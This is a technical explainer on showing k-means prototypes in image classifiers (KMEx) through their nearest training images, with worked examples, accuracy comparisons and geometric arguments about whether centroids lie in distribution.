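# Showing prototypes through their nearest training images, and whether such prototypes are out of distribution

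## What is a prototype, and why must it be turned into a picture?

In image classification, a prototype is a point that represents a group of training images. It lies in the space of vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs, often in the middle of a cluster of similar images. Prototypes are a tool of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models understandable to people. To find out what a classifier has learned from a hundred thousand training images, a person can look at forty representatives instead of the whole set.

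Prototypes, however, are lists of numbers, so a common way to picture each one is to show the training image closest to it. How well that image represents the prototype depends on where the prototype lies, especially on whether any training images are near it.

### From a photograph to a class

A colour photograph of a woodpecker, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network in this example is a ResNet34, a 34-layer design that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. It is an old network, but Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) still used it for their experiments on prototypes in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*.

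The layers halve the width and height of the image five times, down to a grid of 7 by 7 positions, while the number of values at each position grows to 512. The network then averages the 49 positions into one list:

$$z = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{r=1}^{49} h_r$$

Here $h_r$ is the list of 512 numbers at position $r$. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the photograph into $z$, the photograph's embedding. The embedding space is the space of all such vectors.

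A much simpler step turns the embedding into a class. For each class $j$, the network has a weight vector $c_j$, also 512 numbers long, and computes the dot product $z \cdot c_j$ by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It predicts the class with the highest score. On CUB-200, a standard collection of photographs of 200 kinds of birds, the network computes 200 scores per photograph, and if training has gone well, the correct class scores highest.

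Because every image becomes a vector of the same length, one can measure how far apart two images are for the encoder. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between vectors $z$ and $p$ is

$$\|z-p\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (z_i-p_i)^2}.$$

The main alternative is cosine similarity, which compares only directions:

$$\cos(z,p) = \frac{z\cdot p}{\|z\|\,\|p\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025, *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*). It can disagree with Euclidean distance. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 but lie 5 units apart. So the training image closest to a given point can depend on the measure.

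### A point that stands for many images

A prototype has the same format as an image's embedding, which in a ResNet34 is a vector of 512 numbers, so one can compute its distance to any image in the same way as the distance between two images. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) describes prototypes as representatives of a class, used so that people don't have to examine the whole dataset. In the paper's experiment on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, 40 prototypes represent 162,770 training images.

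Some prototypes represent parts of objects, such as a beak or a wing. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys these part-prototype models. They compare each prototype with every position of the grid before any averaging, while a whole-image prototype is compared only with the average.

Nothing in the definition requires a prototype to lie close to the images it stands for. Boubekki and Clemmensen make this vivid with a small theorem. Averaging and dot products can swap places:

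$$\Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_r h_r\Big)\cdot c_j = \frac{1}{49}\sum_r (h_r\cdot c_j)$$

An ordinary classifier's score for a class is therefore the average similarity between the grid positions and the vector $c_j$. Formally, the classifier already compares images with prototypes, which are its weight vectors, one per class.

Weight vectors turn out to be poor prototypes. On CUB-200, the average cosine similarity between a weight vector and the embeddings of its own class was only 0.51. When Boubekki and Clemmensen used the mean embedding of each class instead, the average rose to 0.93. Weight vectors do worse because they only have to separate their class from the others, which they can do while lying far from its embeddings. We would then learn little about the class from a picture of whatever lies nearest to the weight vector.

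Cosine similarity ignores length, and these values can also be high because all the embeddings point roughly the same way. This happened with ProtoPNet, an influential part-prototype network from 2019, whose prototypes had a similarity of 0.98 with their own class and 0.97 with everything else. The class means had a similarity of 0.93 with their own class and 0.47 with other classes, so they do fit their own class more closely.

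### Explaining one answer, or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, while a global explanation describes a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a tumour classifier relies on medically relevant features across a population of patients, which no single case could show.

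Prototypes can provide both local and global explanations. As a local explanation for a photograph of a bird from STL-10, a ten-class set of small images, Gautam and colleagues produced a heat map of the regions that matched the closest prototype. The map highlighted the head, beak, eyes and part of the sky. A global explanation is the row of pictures that represents the class "bird" as a whole, independent of any test photograph. The nearest-image method supplies the pictures for that row, and its reliability matters mainly for global explanation. Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, remark that research on prototypes has paid relatively little attention to this global use.

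Researchers also distinguish explanations by when they arise. A post-hoc method applies a separate procedure to a finished model to interpret its answers, so the interpretation may not match the model's computation. A self-explainable model computes its predictions from the same material it presents as the explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists several other names for such models, including "ante-hoc" and "explainable-by-design", and sorts them into five families. Models in the prototype family make predictions by explicitly comparing the input with representative cases.

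A self-explainable model of this kind typically has an encoder, a set of prototypes, a measure of similarity and a simple rule that turns similarities into a class. Most researchers train these parts together, which is slow and can reduce accuracy. Gautam and colleagues instead proposed the K-Means Explainer (KMEx), which keeps a trained encoder and replaces only the classifier with a rule that picks the class of the nearest prototype. They argue that KMEx is not really a post-hoc method, because the result is a new model that computes its predictions differently. Strictly speaking, the prototypes therefore explain the new model, and they may not explain the old one even though the two share an encoder.

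### How k-means finds its centroids

KMEx gets its prototypes from k-means, one of the most widely used methods for sorting data into clusters. Given embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and a chosen number $k$, the method looks for $k$ points $c_1,\dots,c_k$ that make this total small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j}\ \|z_i-c_j\|^2$$

The formula adds up the squared distance from each embedding to its nearest point. The embeddings that share a nearest point form a cluster, and the mean of a cluster is its centroid.

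The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, assigns each embedding to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

Suppose there are six one-number "embeddings": 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 15. Let $k$ be 2, and let the centroids start at 1 and 2, a poor choice that gives a total squared distance of 315. Only the first number is closest to the centroid at 1, so the remaining five are assigned to the other centroid, which moves to their mean, 8.2. Now 2 and 3 are closer to the first centroid, so they switch to it. The centroids move to 2 and 12, the total falls to 16, and further steps change nothing.

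The mean is the right place to move to because of an identity. For a cluster $S$ with mean $m$, and any candidate point $c$,

$$\sum_{i\in S}\|z_i-c\|^2=\sum_{i\in S}\|z_i-m\|^2+|S|\,\|m-c\|^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = m$, so the second step never raises the total. The first step never raises it either, because it only moves a point to a nearer centroid.

The procedure can still stop at a poor solution, and where it stops depends on where it starts. The standard precaution is k-means++, which picks actual data points as starting centroids and favours points far from those it has already picked. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of k-means++* (Reddy, 2026) shows that with five centroids, the number Gautam and colleagues used per class on most of their datasets, the expected total after such a start is at most 6.70 times the best possible one, and that some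 datasets come arbitrarily close to that limit. This is a worst case, and Lloyd's algorithm can only improve on it. Still, with the same encoder and the same images, a different start can lead k-means to different centroids, and so to different pictures.

### Why the point needs a picture

In the small example, one centroid ended at 2, which happens to be a data point, and the other ended at 12, which is not. With real embeddings, a centroid usually doesn't coincide with any data point. STL-10 has 5,000 training images, so with five prototypes for each of its ten classes, a centroid averages about 100 embeddings. A training image would sit exactly at the centroid only if its embedding matched that average in all 512 numbers. The encoder might map some arrangement of pixels to exactly this point, but those pixels would not necessarily look like a photograph of anything.

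A person also cannot read the vector directly. The numbers in an embedding have no labels, so a birdwatcher cannot learn anything about woodpeckers from a list of 512 of them.

There are three ways to get a picture:

- Decode the vector, with a second network that has learned to turn embeddings back into images.
- Move the prototype onto a real example, as ProtoPNet does when it replaces each prototype with the embedding of the closest patch of a training image.
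- Leave the prototype where it is and retrieve the real images whose embeddings lie nearest, which is what KMEx does.

Retrieval is the easiest of these methods, since it needs no extra network and no change to the prototypes. But the image a viewer sees does not exactly match the point the model computes with.

The larger the gap between a prototype and its nearest data point, the more it matters. In the example, the nearest data point to the centroid at 12 is 11, a typical member of its cluster. Suppose another method had placed a prototype at 6. The nearest data point is 3, which belongs to a tight group well away from 6. A search for the nearest image would still return it, because there is always a nearest image. The picture would look as convincing as a good match, so a viewer would get a clear but wrong idea of what the prototype represents.

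An image is informally called "out of distribution" when it is unlike the training data, as a chest X-ray is for a classifier trained only on images of birds. A prototype is usually called out of distribution when it lies where there are no training images, but researchers have several formal tests for this, and their results can differ.

Gautam and colleagues found that several earlier models had prototypes that were never the closest one to any training image, and they noted that "there might be no data" near such a prototype. Researchers also rarely test whether explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model does. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 offered explicit explanations through parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

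Gautam and colleagues don't expect this difficulty with their own prototypes. They argue that the problem k-means solves makes it "unlikely for a prototype to be out of distribution", so they consider the nearest training images an acceptable approximation.

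## How are the nearest training images found?

KMEx starts from a network that someone has already trained, together with its training images and their class labels. Gautam and colleagues convert the network and produce the pictures as follows:

1. Run every training image through the encoder, and store its embedding along with its label.
2. For each class separately, run k-means on the embeddings of that class. The centroids are the prototypes of the class.
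3. Discard the old classifier. To classify a new image, compute its embedding $z$, measure the Euclidean distance from $z$ to every prototype of every class, and predict the class of the nearest one.
4. For each prototype $p$, find the stored embedding $z_i$ with the smallest distance $\|z_i-p\|$, and show image $i$ as the picture of $p$.

Clustering each class separately gives every prototype an unambiguous label. If k-means ran on all the images at once, it could put two similar species into one cluster, and the centroid would belong to neither.

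Even for the faces of CelebA, the search in the last step takes only about 6.5 million distance calculations, which a modern computer can do in seconds. The clustering takes longer because k-means repeats its comparisons at every iteration. For very large datasets, Gautam and colleagues suggest clustering only a subset of the images or using a faster implementation.

### One cluster by hand

Suppose that an encoder produces only two numbers per image, and that k-means has put four photographs of woodpeckers into one cluster. Their embeddings are (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 1). The centroid is their mean:

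$$p=\left(\frac{0+4+0+2}{4},\ \frac{0+0+4+1}{4}\right)=(1.5,\ 1.25)$$

The four photographs are 1.95, 2.80, 3.13 and 0.56 away from this point, so the fourth, at (2, 1), is the picture for the prototype. A viewer never sees the other three, although each influenced the centroid's position as much as the fourth did.

A second class has three photographs of gulls, at (5, 4), (6, 6) and (7, 2). Their centroid is (6, 4), and its picture is the nearest photograph, the gull at (5, 4), one unit away.

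A new photograph has the embedding (3, 2). Its distance is $\sqrt{1.5^2+0.75^2}\approx 1.68$ to the woodpecker centroid and $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}\approx 3.61$ to the gull centroid. KMEx therefore predicts "woodpecker" and shows the woodpecker at (2, 1) as the explanation. One picture is enough to explain the prediction because only the nearest prototype determines the class. The new photograph is 1.41 from the one shown, but KMEx doesn't use that distance to make the prediction.

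### What the new classifier costs

A rule based on distances may look very different from the dot products of an ordinary classifier, but the two are close relatives. The squared distance expands to

$$\|z-p\|^2=\|z\|^2-2\,z\cdot p+\|p\|^2.$$

The term $\|z\|^2$ is the same for every prototype, so the nearest prototype is the one with the highest value of $z\cdot p-\tfrac{1}{2}\|p\|^2$, which is a dot product plus a constant for each prototype. With one prototype per class, KMEx is a linear classifier that uses class means as its weight vectors. With five, each class's score is the highest of its five prototypes' scores. If the encoder separates the classes well, there is little reason to expect this change to hurt performance.

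Gautam and colleagues tested this on seven datasets with a ResNet34, using 20 prototypes per class for CelebA and five for the rest. They compared KMEx with ProtoPNet and two other self-explainable models that learn their prototypes during training. FLINT (2021) trains a second network to interpret the classifier and uses weights of that network as prototypes. ProtoVAE (2022) includes a decoder that can turn prototypes back into images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, and full training time in seconds.

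| Dataset | ResNet34 accuracy | KMEx accuracy | KMEx time | ProtoPNet time | FLINT time | ProtoVAE time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4 | 99.4 | 346 | 3,597 | 429 | 5,030 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 92.4 | 92.3 | 330 | 3,492 | 437 | 2,725 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6 | 92.4 | 348 | 3,006 | 569 | 6,055 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 85.6 | 85.3 | 626 | 6,441 | 1,089 | 6,313 |
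| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 91.8 | 91.9 | 182 | 733 | 237 | 804 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.5 | 86.6 | 662 | 10,806 | 1,123 | 5,694 |
| CelebA (faces, male or female) | 98.5 | 98.3 | 3,975 | 20,885 | 4,489 | 44,857 |

KMEx's accuracy is always within 0.3 points of the original network's. These datasets have at most ten classes, but the result also holds for the 200 bird species of CUB-200, where accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.4%. The other models' accuracy varied more. ProtoPNet was 2.0 points more accurate than KMEx on SVHN but 3.8 points less accurate on STL-10.

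ProtoPNet took between 4 and 16 times as long to train as KMEx, ProtoVAE between 4 and 17 times, and FLINT between 1.1 and 1.7 times. Part of the gap comes from the training schedules. ProtoVAE, for example, went through the data twice as many times. But the KMEx figures include training the ResNet34 itself. If a trained network is already available, KMEx only requires computing the embeddings and clustering them, while the other three methods require a new round of training.

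Researchers now make the same substitution outside image classification. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) replaces the trained classifier with one centroid per class on fixed encoders for images, text and sound. When evaluating an example, it leaves that example out of its class's centroid. Otherwise the example would pull the mean slightly towards itself and look closer to its class than a new example would.

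The choice of clustering method mattered far more than the change of classifier. Gautam and colleagues also tried bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits the data in two, and accuracy fell to 75.1% on MNIST and 26.4% on QuickDraw. They suggest that with so few prototypes, the repeated splits leave centroids away from where the data accumulate. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bisecting k-means also averages groups of images, and if each group came from a single class, the averages should still separate digits that the encoder tells apart almost perfectly. The implementation may have contributed.

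### How many prototypes?

KMEx adds only one setting to those of the original network, the number of prototypes per class, which the user has to choose in advance. This number can differ between classes, so a varied class can have more prototypes than a uniform one.

One prototype per class is often not enough. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) points out that a single mean under-represents a class whose images form several visual sub-groups. It recommends running k-means within the class, which requires storing k times as many vectors. Suppose half the photographs of a species show it in flight and half show it perched. The class mean may then lie between the two groups, and the image nearest to it may be typical of neither.

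Extra prototypes improve accuracy modestly when the encoder is well suited to the task. In *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2022) trained networks from the start to classify by the nearest centroid. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 77.31% with one centroid per class to 77.80% with four. An ordinary classifier on the same architecture reached 77.52%.

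Adding prototypes can help much more when the encoder wasn't trained for the classes in question. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) used an encoder trained on unlabelled endoscopy images, clustered the embeddings of small image patches within each class, and showed each prototype as its nearest real patch. They measured how well classifiers told normal from abnormal tissue by AUC, the chance that a random abnormal image gets a higher score than a random normal one. With a simple classifier that used only the nearest prototypes, AUC rose from 0.65 with five prototypes per class to 0.82 with fifteen. With their own classifier, which combines similarities to all the prototypes, it rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Nine prototypes per class were enough for most of the improvement.

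In the KMEx experiments, using more prototypes changed almost none of the measured scores. The exception was STL-10, where some prototypes became redundant and were no longer the nearest prototype to any training image. Accuracy is therefore little help in choosing the number of prototypes, which depends mostly on how many pictures a person is willing to look at and how much variety they need to see.

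### Euclidean distance or cosine similarity?

In the example with woodpeckers and gulls, this choice changes the prediction. The new photograph at (3, 2) lies in the same direction from the origin as the gull centroid at (6, 4), so their cosine similarity is 1. The photograph's cosine similarity to the woodpecker centroid is 0.994. A classifier based on cosine similarity would therefore predict "gull", whereas KMEx predicts "woodpecker".

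The pictures can change too. Of the seven training photographs, the gull at (5, 4) has the highest cosine similarity to the woodpecker centroid, 0.9998, compared with 0.973 for the woodpecker at (2, 1). The woodpecker prototype would then come with a picture of a gull.

Gautam and colleagues compared seven measures of similarity:

- the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries
- Euclidean distance
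- two logarithmic functions of Euclidean distance, one of them from ProtoPNet
- a normalised version of Euclidean distance
- the dot product
- cosine similarity

Except for the normalised version, the distance-based measures gave very similar results for accuracy, the share of unused prototypes and prototype diversity. Accuracy cannot differ between Euclidean distance and the two logarithmic functions, because both functions fall steadily as Euclidean distance grows and so always select the same nearest prototype.

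The measures did differ in robustness. The robustness test gradually replaces an image's pixels with noise, starting with those the explanation rates as least relevant. An explanation is robust if the predicted probability stays high for a long time. Euclidean distance, the sum of absolute differences and the dot product did best on this test. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to how the measures behave far from a prototype, where these three keep changing without limit while the others level off. They found that Euclidean distance performed best overall.

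There is also a simpler reason to prefer it. K-means minimises squared Euclidean distances, so its centroids are central in that sense and not necessarily in any other. Cosine similarity is common in related models, however. Wang and colleagues use it to find the training image closest to each centroid, and several part-prototype networks scale their vectors to length 1 and compare only directions, which can improve accuracy. A user who wants cosine similarity in KMEx can scale all the embeddings to length 1 before clustering them. Then

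$$\|z-p\|^2=1+\|p\|^2-2\,\|p\|\cos(z,p),$$

and for any given prototype $p$, the image at the smallest distance is also the one with the highest cosine similarity. The two measures can still disagree about which of several prototypes is nearest to an image, because the centroids themselves generally have different lengths.

### Where to search, and how many images to show

Gautam and colleagues describe the picture as the closest image in the training set. Searching only the prototype's class, or only its cluster, can give different results. Suppose one cluster consists of images at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with its centroid at (0, 0), and another cluster of the same class consists of images at (0, 2.5) and (0, 5.5), with its centroid at (0, 4). Each image is closest to its own cluster's centroid, so k-means would leave these clusters unchanged. But the image nearest to (0, 0) is at (0, 2.5),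 in the other cluster. A search within the first cluster would return an image 3 units away instead of 2.5.

It is less clear how often the class restriction matters in practice. The best measurement comes from ProtoTree, a part-prototype model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree and lets several classes share one. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, compared a search of all training images with a search restricted to the classes that the tree can still predict after the prototype. On CUB-200, the restriction increased the distance to the nearest patch by an average of 0.00006, compared with distances of around 0.002 to 0.004. Accuracy was 82.20% either way. They argue for the restriction because it can make the pictures easier to understand. For example, one prototype seemed to stand for a white belly,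 and a picture of a similar species helps a person compare it with a bird.

But ProtoTree's training pulls prototypes very close to actual patches. KMEx has no such step, so the difference could be larger for k-means centroids.

An unrestricted search can expose a bad prototype. *This Looks Like That* (2018), the paper that introduced ProtoPNet, reports that when a prototype's nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually represents background and can be removed from the model. A search within the class would hide this warning, so it makes sense to search the whole training set first and check the labels of the results, even if the final display only uses images from the right class.

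A single image also doesn't tell the viewer which of its features matter. If the picture shows a blue bird with a long tail, the prototype might stand for the colour, the shape or the branch the bird is sitting on. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore show several images per prototype, so that a viewer can look for what the images have in common. In their model, a prototype is a ball around a central point instead of the point alone. Every training patch inside the ball counts as equally similar to the prototype and can serve as its picture. If a ball contains no training patches, the model discards it. Accuracy stayed close to that of the models they modified.

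KMEx has no such balls, but it can easily return the five or ten nearest images instead of one. The later images are less representative than the first. In the woodpecker cluster, the second-nearest photograph is 3.5 times as far from the centroid as the nearest. Printing the distance under each picture would let a viewer see this.

### From whole images to regions

So far, each prototype has stood for whole images, but averaging over the grid loses what each part of the photograph contributed. Gautam and colleagues tried a simple version of KMEx that skips the averaging. It clusters the positions of all the images of a class, assigns each position of a new image to its nearest prototype, and predicts the class with the most votes. On CUB-200, with ten prototypes per class, its accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 78.6% for the original network.

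Boubekki and Clemmensen developed this idea further in 2026. A ResNet34 has four main blocks of layers. Their B4 version uses only the output of the fourth block, the grid that the network would otherwise average. The B234 version combines the outputs of the second, third and fourth blocks. The earlier blocks have finer grids and respond to simpler features, so using them can outline a region more precisely.

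Because the grids differ in size, B234 first enlarges them to a common resolution by interpolation. It then scales the output of each block and joins the lists of numbers at each position into one long list. With $u^{(b)}$ for the enlarged output of block $b$ and $D_b$ for the number of values it has per position, the scaled output is

$$\frac{u^{(b)}}{D_b\,\|u^{(b)}\|}.$$

From there, both versions work the same way. K-means finds prototypes for each class among these lists, each position of a new image is assigned to its nearest prototype, and the class with the most positions is the prediction. The assignments also form a map that divides the image into regions, one for each prototype that occurs in it. The viewer sees this map next to the training regions closest to each prototype, in matching colours.

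Boubekki and Clemmensen used five region prototypes per class on MNIST and STL-10 and ten on CUB-200. They report these accuracies on test images, in per cent:

| Model | MNIST | STL-10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet34 | 99.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| KMEx | 99.4 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| B4 | 99.4 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| B234 | 98.5 | 77.9 | 52.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4 | 72.7 | 66.4 |

B4 loses almost no accuracy on the first two datasets and 3.9 points on CUB-200, less than half the loss of the simple version. The scaling step may account for some of the improvement. B234 loses much more accuracy. In their abstract, Boubekki and Clemmensen call its loss slight, which is fair for MNIST, but on CUB-200 it loses 26 points. Even on the CUB-200 training images, it gets only 85.5% right, while the other versions of KMEx get 100%.

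Boubekki and Clemmensen explain that features from earlier blocks make the class signal less distinct. The voting rule probably adds to the problem, since even positions that show only sky or leaves get a vote, and many bird species share the same backgrounds. The scaling formula may matter as well. The second block of a ResNet34 has 128 values per position and the fourth has 512, so dividing by $D_b$ leaves the second block's part four times as long as the fourth's. In a squared distance it can carry up to sixteen times the weight, so the clusters may follow colours and textures more than species. Boubekki and Clemmensen did not test other weightings.

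Using regions also makes the clustering much more demanding. CUB-200 has about 6,000 training images, so KMEx clusters about 6,000 embeddings. B4 has 49 positions per image, which gives nearly 300,000 lists to cluster. B234 would have 4.7 million at the second block's resolution of 28 by 28 positions. Boubekki and Clemmensen name this as the main limitation of their method, although their preliminary results suggest that accuracy remains stable when k-means uses only a subset of the training data.

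## Why is a k-means centroid expected to be in distribution?

The pictures in KMEx are only as reliable as the claim that k-means is unlikely to place a prototype out of distribution. Gautam and colleagues make this claim in a single sentence, citing the problem that k-means solves but leaving out the steps of the argument, which are mostly simple geometry. Elsewhere in the paper, they add that k-means approximates the peaks in the density of the embeddings.

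### A centroid stays among the embeddings it averages

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A centroid is the equally weighted average of its cluster's members, so it always lies in their convex hull.

A centroid is an average of embeddings, so it satisfies any linear constraint that all the embeddings satisfy. This rules out some out-of-distribution positions. For example, a ResNet34 sets negative values to zero at the end of every block, so its embeddings and their centroids have no negative entries, whereas a freely learned vector can have them anywhere.

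A centroid also tends to stay on the right side of the original classifier's boundaries. Suppose the classifier gives every image in a cluster $S$ a higher score for class $j$ than for some other class $l$. The difference between the two scores at the centroid $m$ is the average of the differences for the members:

$$m\cdot c_j-m\cdot c_l=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left(z_i\cdot c_j-z_i\cdot c_l\right)>0.$$

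So if the original network classifies every member correctly, it would also put the centroid in the right class. Boubekki and Clemmensen's ResNet34 classified 100.0% of the training images correctly on MNIST and CUB-200, and 95.6% on STL-10, so this holds for almost every centroid on the first two datasets. But a linear classifier's region for a class usually extends without limit, so a point can be in the right region and still be far from any image.

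In *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025) consider it an advantage when a method's representatives lie in the convex hull of the data, because they then "stay within the feasible data domain". Archetypal analysis picks extreme representatives on the boundary of the hull, whereas clustering picks typical ones. Both kinds lie in the hull, so a point in the hull isn't necessarily typical. Parts of the hull can also contain little data. In their example, three extreme versions of the handwritten digit 9 form the corners of a triangle, and more images project near its corners and sides than near its middle.

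### How far away can the nearest image be?

Distances give a stronger guarantee, but only for a cluster that contains at least one image. The best k-means solution has no empty clusters when there are more distinct embeddings than centroids, because moving an empty cluster's centroid onto an embedding that doesn't already coincide with a centroid would lower the total squared distance. Lloyd's algorithm doesn't always reach the best solution, but empty clusters are rare with few centroids and many images.

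For a cluster $S$ with centroid $m$, define the root-mean-square radius $r$ by

$$r^2=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|z_i-m\|^2.$$

The smallest number in a list cannot exceed the average of the list, so

$$\min_{i\in S}\|z_i-m\|^2\le r^2.$$

The nearest member is therefore at most $r$ away from the centroid. In the cluster of four woodpeckers, the squared distances average 5.44, so $r$ is 2.33, and the nearest photograph is 0.56 away. The nearest image in the whole training set is at least as close as the nearest member.

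This is probably what Gautam and colleagues mean by the problem that k-means solves. K-means minimises the sum of $|S|\,r^2$ over all clusters, which is the same as minimising the average of the squared guarantees, weighted by the number of images in each cluster. No other point offers a better guarantee of this kind for the same cluster. The identity that explains why centroids move to the mean also shows that the root-mean-square distance from any point $c$ to the members is $\sqrt{r^2+\|m-c\|^2}$, which is smallest at the centroid.

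The guarantee also covers more than one image. At most a quarter of a cluster can be more than $2r$ from the centroid, since otherwise those images alone would push the average squared distance above $r^2$. And a centroid is closer to the members, on the whole, than they are to each other. For a cluster of $n$ images, the average squared distance between two different members is

$$\frac{2n}{n-1}\,r^2,$$

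so for a large cluster, the typical distance between two members is about 1.4 times $r$. Among the woodpeckers, it is 3.81, compared with 2.33 from the centroid. If being in distribution just meant having a small average distance to the images of a cluster, a centroid would pass more easily than most real photographs.

The argument is weak when $r$ is large. The bound limits the distance from the centroid to its nearest image relative to the spread of the cluster, not relative to the gaps between neighbouring images. A tight cluster must therefore have an image close to its centroid, but the centroid of a widely spread cluster can be far from every member, since some arrangements leave them all exactly $r$ away.

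### Centroids as approximate peaks

The other argument is about density. Gautam and colleagues want the prototypes to lie where the embeddings accumulate, at the peaks of a density made up of Gaussians (bell curves). Fitting such a density takes a lot of computation in many dimensions, so they use k-means as an approximation. If a centroid did lie on a peak, most people would consider it in distribution.

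The model closest to k-means is a mixture of $k$ round Gaussians of equal width $\sigma$ and equal weight, centred at $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$. In $D$ dimensions, its density at a point $z$ is

$$f(z)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{D/2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-\mu_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The standard way to fit a mixture model, expectation maximisation (EM), divides each embedding among the centres. An embedding halfway between two centres might belong half to each. Each centre then moves to the mean of the embeddings, weighted by its share of each. K-means instead assigns each embedding entirely to the nearest centre.

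Lücke and Forster (2017), in *k-means as a variational EM approximation of Gaussian mixture models*, proved that this is a proper approximation for any width $\sigma$, whereas the older derivation needed the width to shrink to zero. Each iteration of k-means raises a lower bound on the mixture's log-likelihood, a measure of how well the mixture fits the data, until the clusters stop changing. The gap between the bound and the true value is

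$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \rho_n,$$

where $\rho_n$ is the share of embedding $n$ that the mixture would give to its nearest centre. If the clusters are well separated, every share is close to 1 and the gap is close to zero. An embedding split evenly between two centres contributes $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the average.

The approximation is thus looser where clusters overlap. Lücke and Forster tested k-means on 25 artificial clusters. When the clusters formed a regular grid, the best runs found all the centres and the gap was small. When the clusters were placed at random and overlapped unevenly, the gap grew and some centres were displaced. Dividing each point between its two nearest centres could prevent this. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering* (2013) predicts more generally that k-means tends to find clusters that overlap less than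 those found by EM.

With enough noise, k-means can miss the centres altogether. *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) reports an experiment on noisy copies of two portraits, in which EM recovered the portraits accurately while k-means returned images that looked like noise. *Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models* (2024) describes a related effect in pure noise. After one round of assigning each point to the best-matching of twelve templates and averaging each group, the averages resembled the templates.

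Clustering is usually easier than this with a trained encoder, at least between classes. Training pushes the classes apart but doesn't directly encourage the network to separate sub-groups within a class, such as birds in flight and perched birds. KMEx runs k-means within each class, where these sub-groups are more likely to overlap.

Overlap may matter less in a ResNet34's 512 dimensions than the examples suggest. In the mixture that matches k-means, $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance to the nearest centroid divided by the number of dimensions. If an embedding's squared distances to its two nearest centroids differ by 5% of that average, the formula gives the farther centroid a share $e^{-12.8}$ times that of the nearer one, or about three millionths. For such an embedding, k-means and the mixture practically agree. This agreement depends on the assumption that the clusters are equally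 wide in all 512 directions. If the embeddings vary mostly along a few directions, a mixture of round Gaussians describes their density poorly, even though k-means closely approximates that mixture.

#### The centres of a mixture are not always its peaks

Even a perfect fit might not put a centroid on a peak, because a mixture's centres and peaks can be in different places. Suppose the data come in equal parts from two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and 1. They overlap so much that their sum has a single peak, at 0. K-means with two centroids places them at about −1.17 and 1.17, so they match neither the centres nor the peak. The density there is still 89% of its highest value, so the centroids are in a well-populated region.

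A mixture can have more or fewer peaks than centres. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) shows a mixture of three components with only one peak and a mixture of five with three peaks. Extra peaks can also appear where components overlap. Okahara and Kobayashi (2026), in *Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Components Have at Most Four Modes*, proved that three Gaussians of the same shape can have at most four peaks in two or more dimensions. A fourth peak is possible only if the centres form an acute triangle after the space is rescaled to make the Gaussians round. Asking k-means for five prototypes therefore doesn't mean that the class has a peak for each one.

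There is a sense in which a centroid is exactly a peak, and it shows how much detail k-means ignores. One can estimate the density of a single cluster by placing a small bell curve of width $\sigma$ on each of its embeddings and adding them up. If $\sigma$ is much larger than the cluster, each curve is nearly a parabola over the region of interest, and the sum at a point $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_{i\in S}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_i-c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\approx |S|-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in S}\|z_i-c\|^2.$$

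The right-hand side is highest at the mean, which makes the centroid the peak of a density so blurred that the whole cluster looks like one broad hill. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *The K-Modes Algorithm for Clustering*, use this relationship to build a method that starts with k-means and gradually reduces the blur, so that each centroid moves towards a peak of its own cluster. How far it moves depends on the cluster, and it hardly moves in a compact, symmetrical cluster with one peak at the centre.

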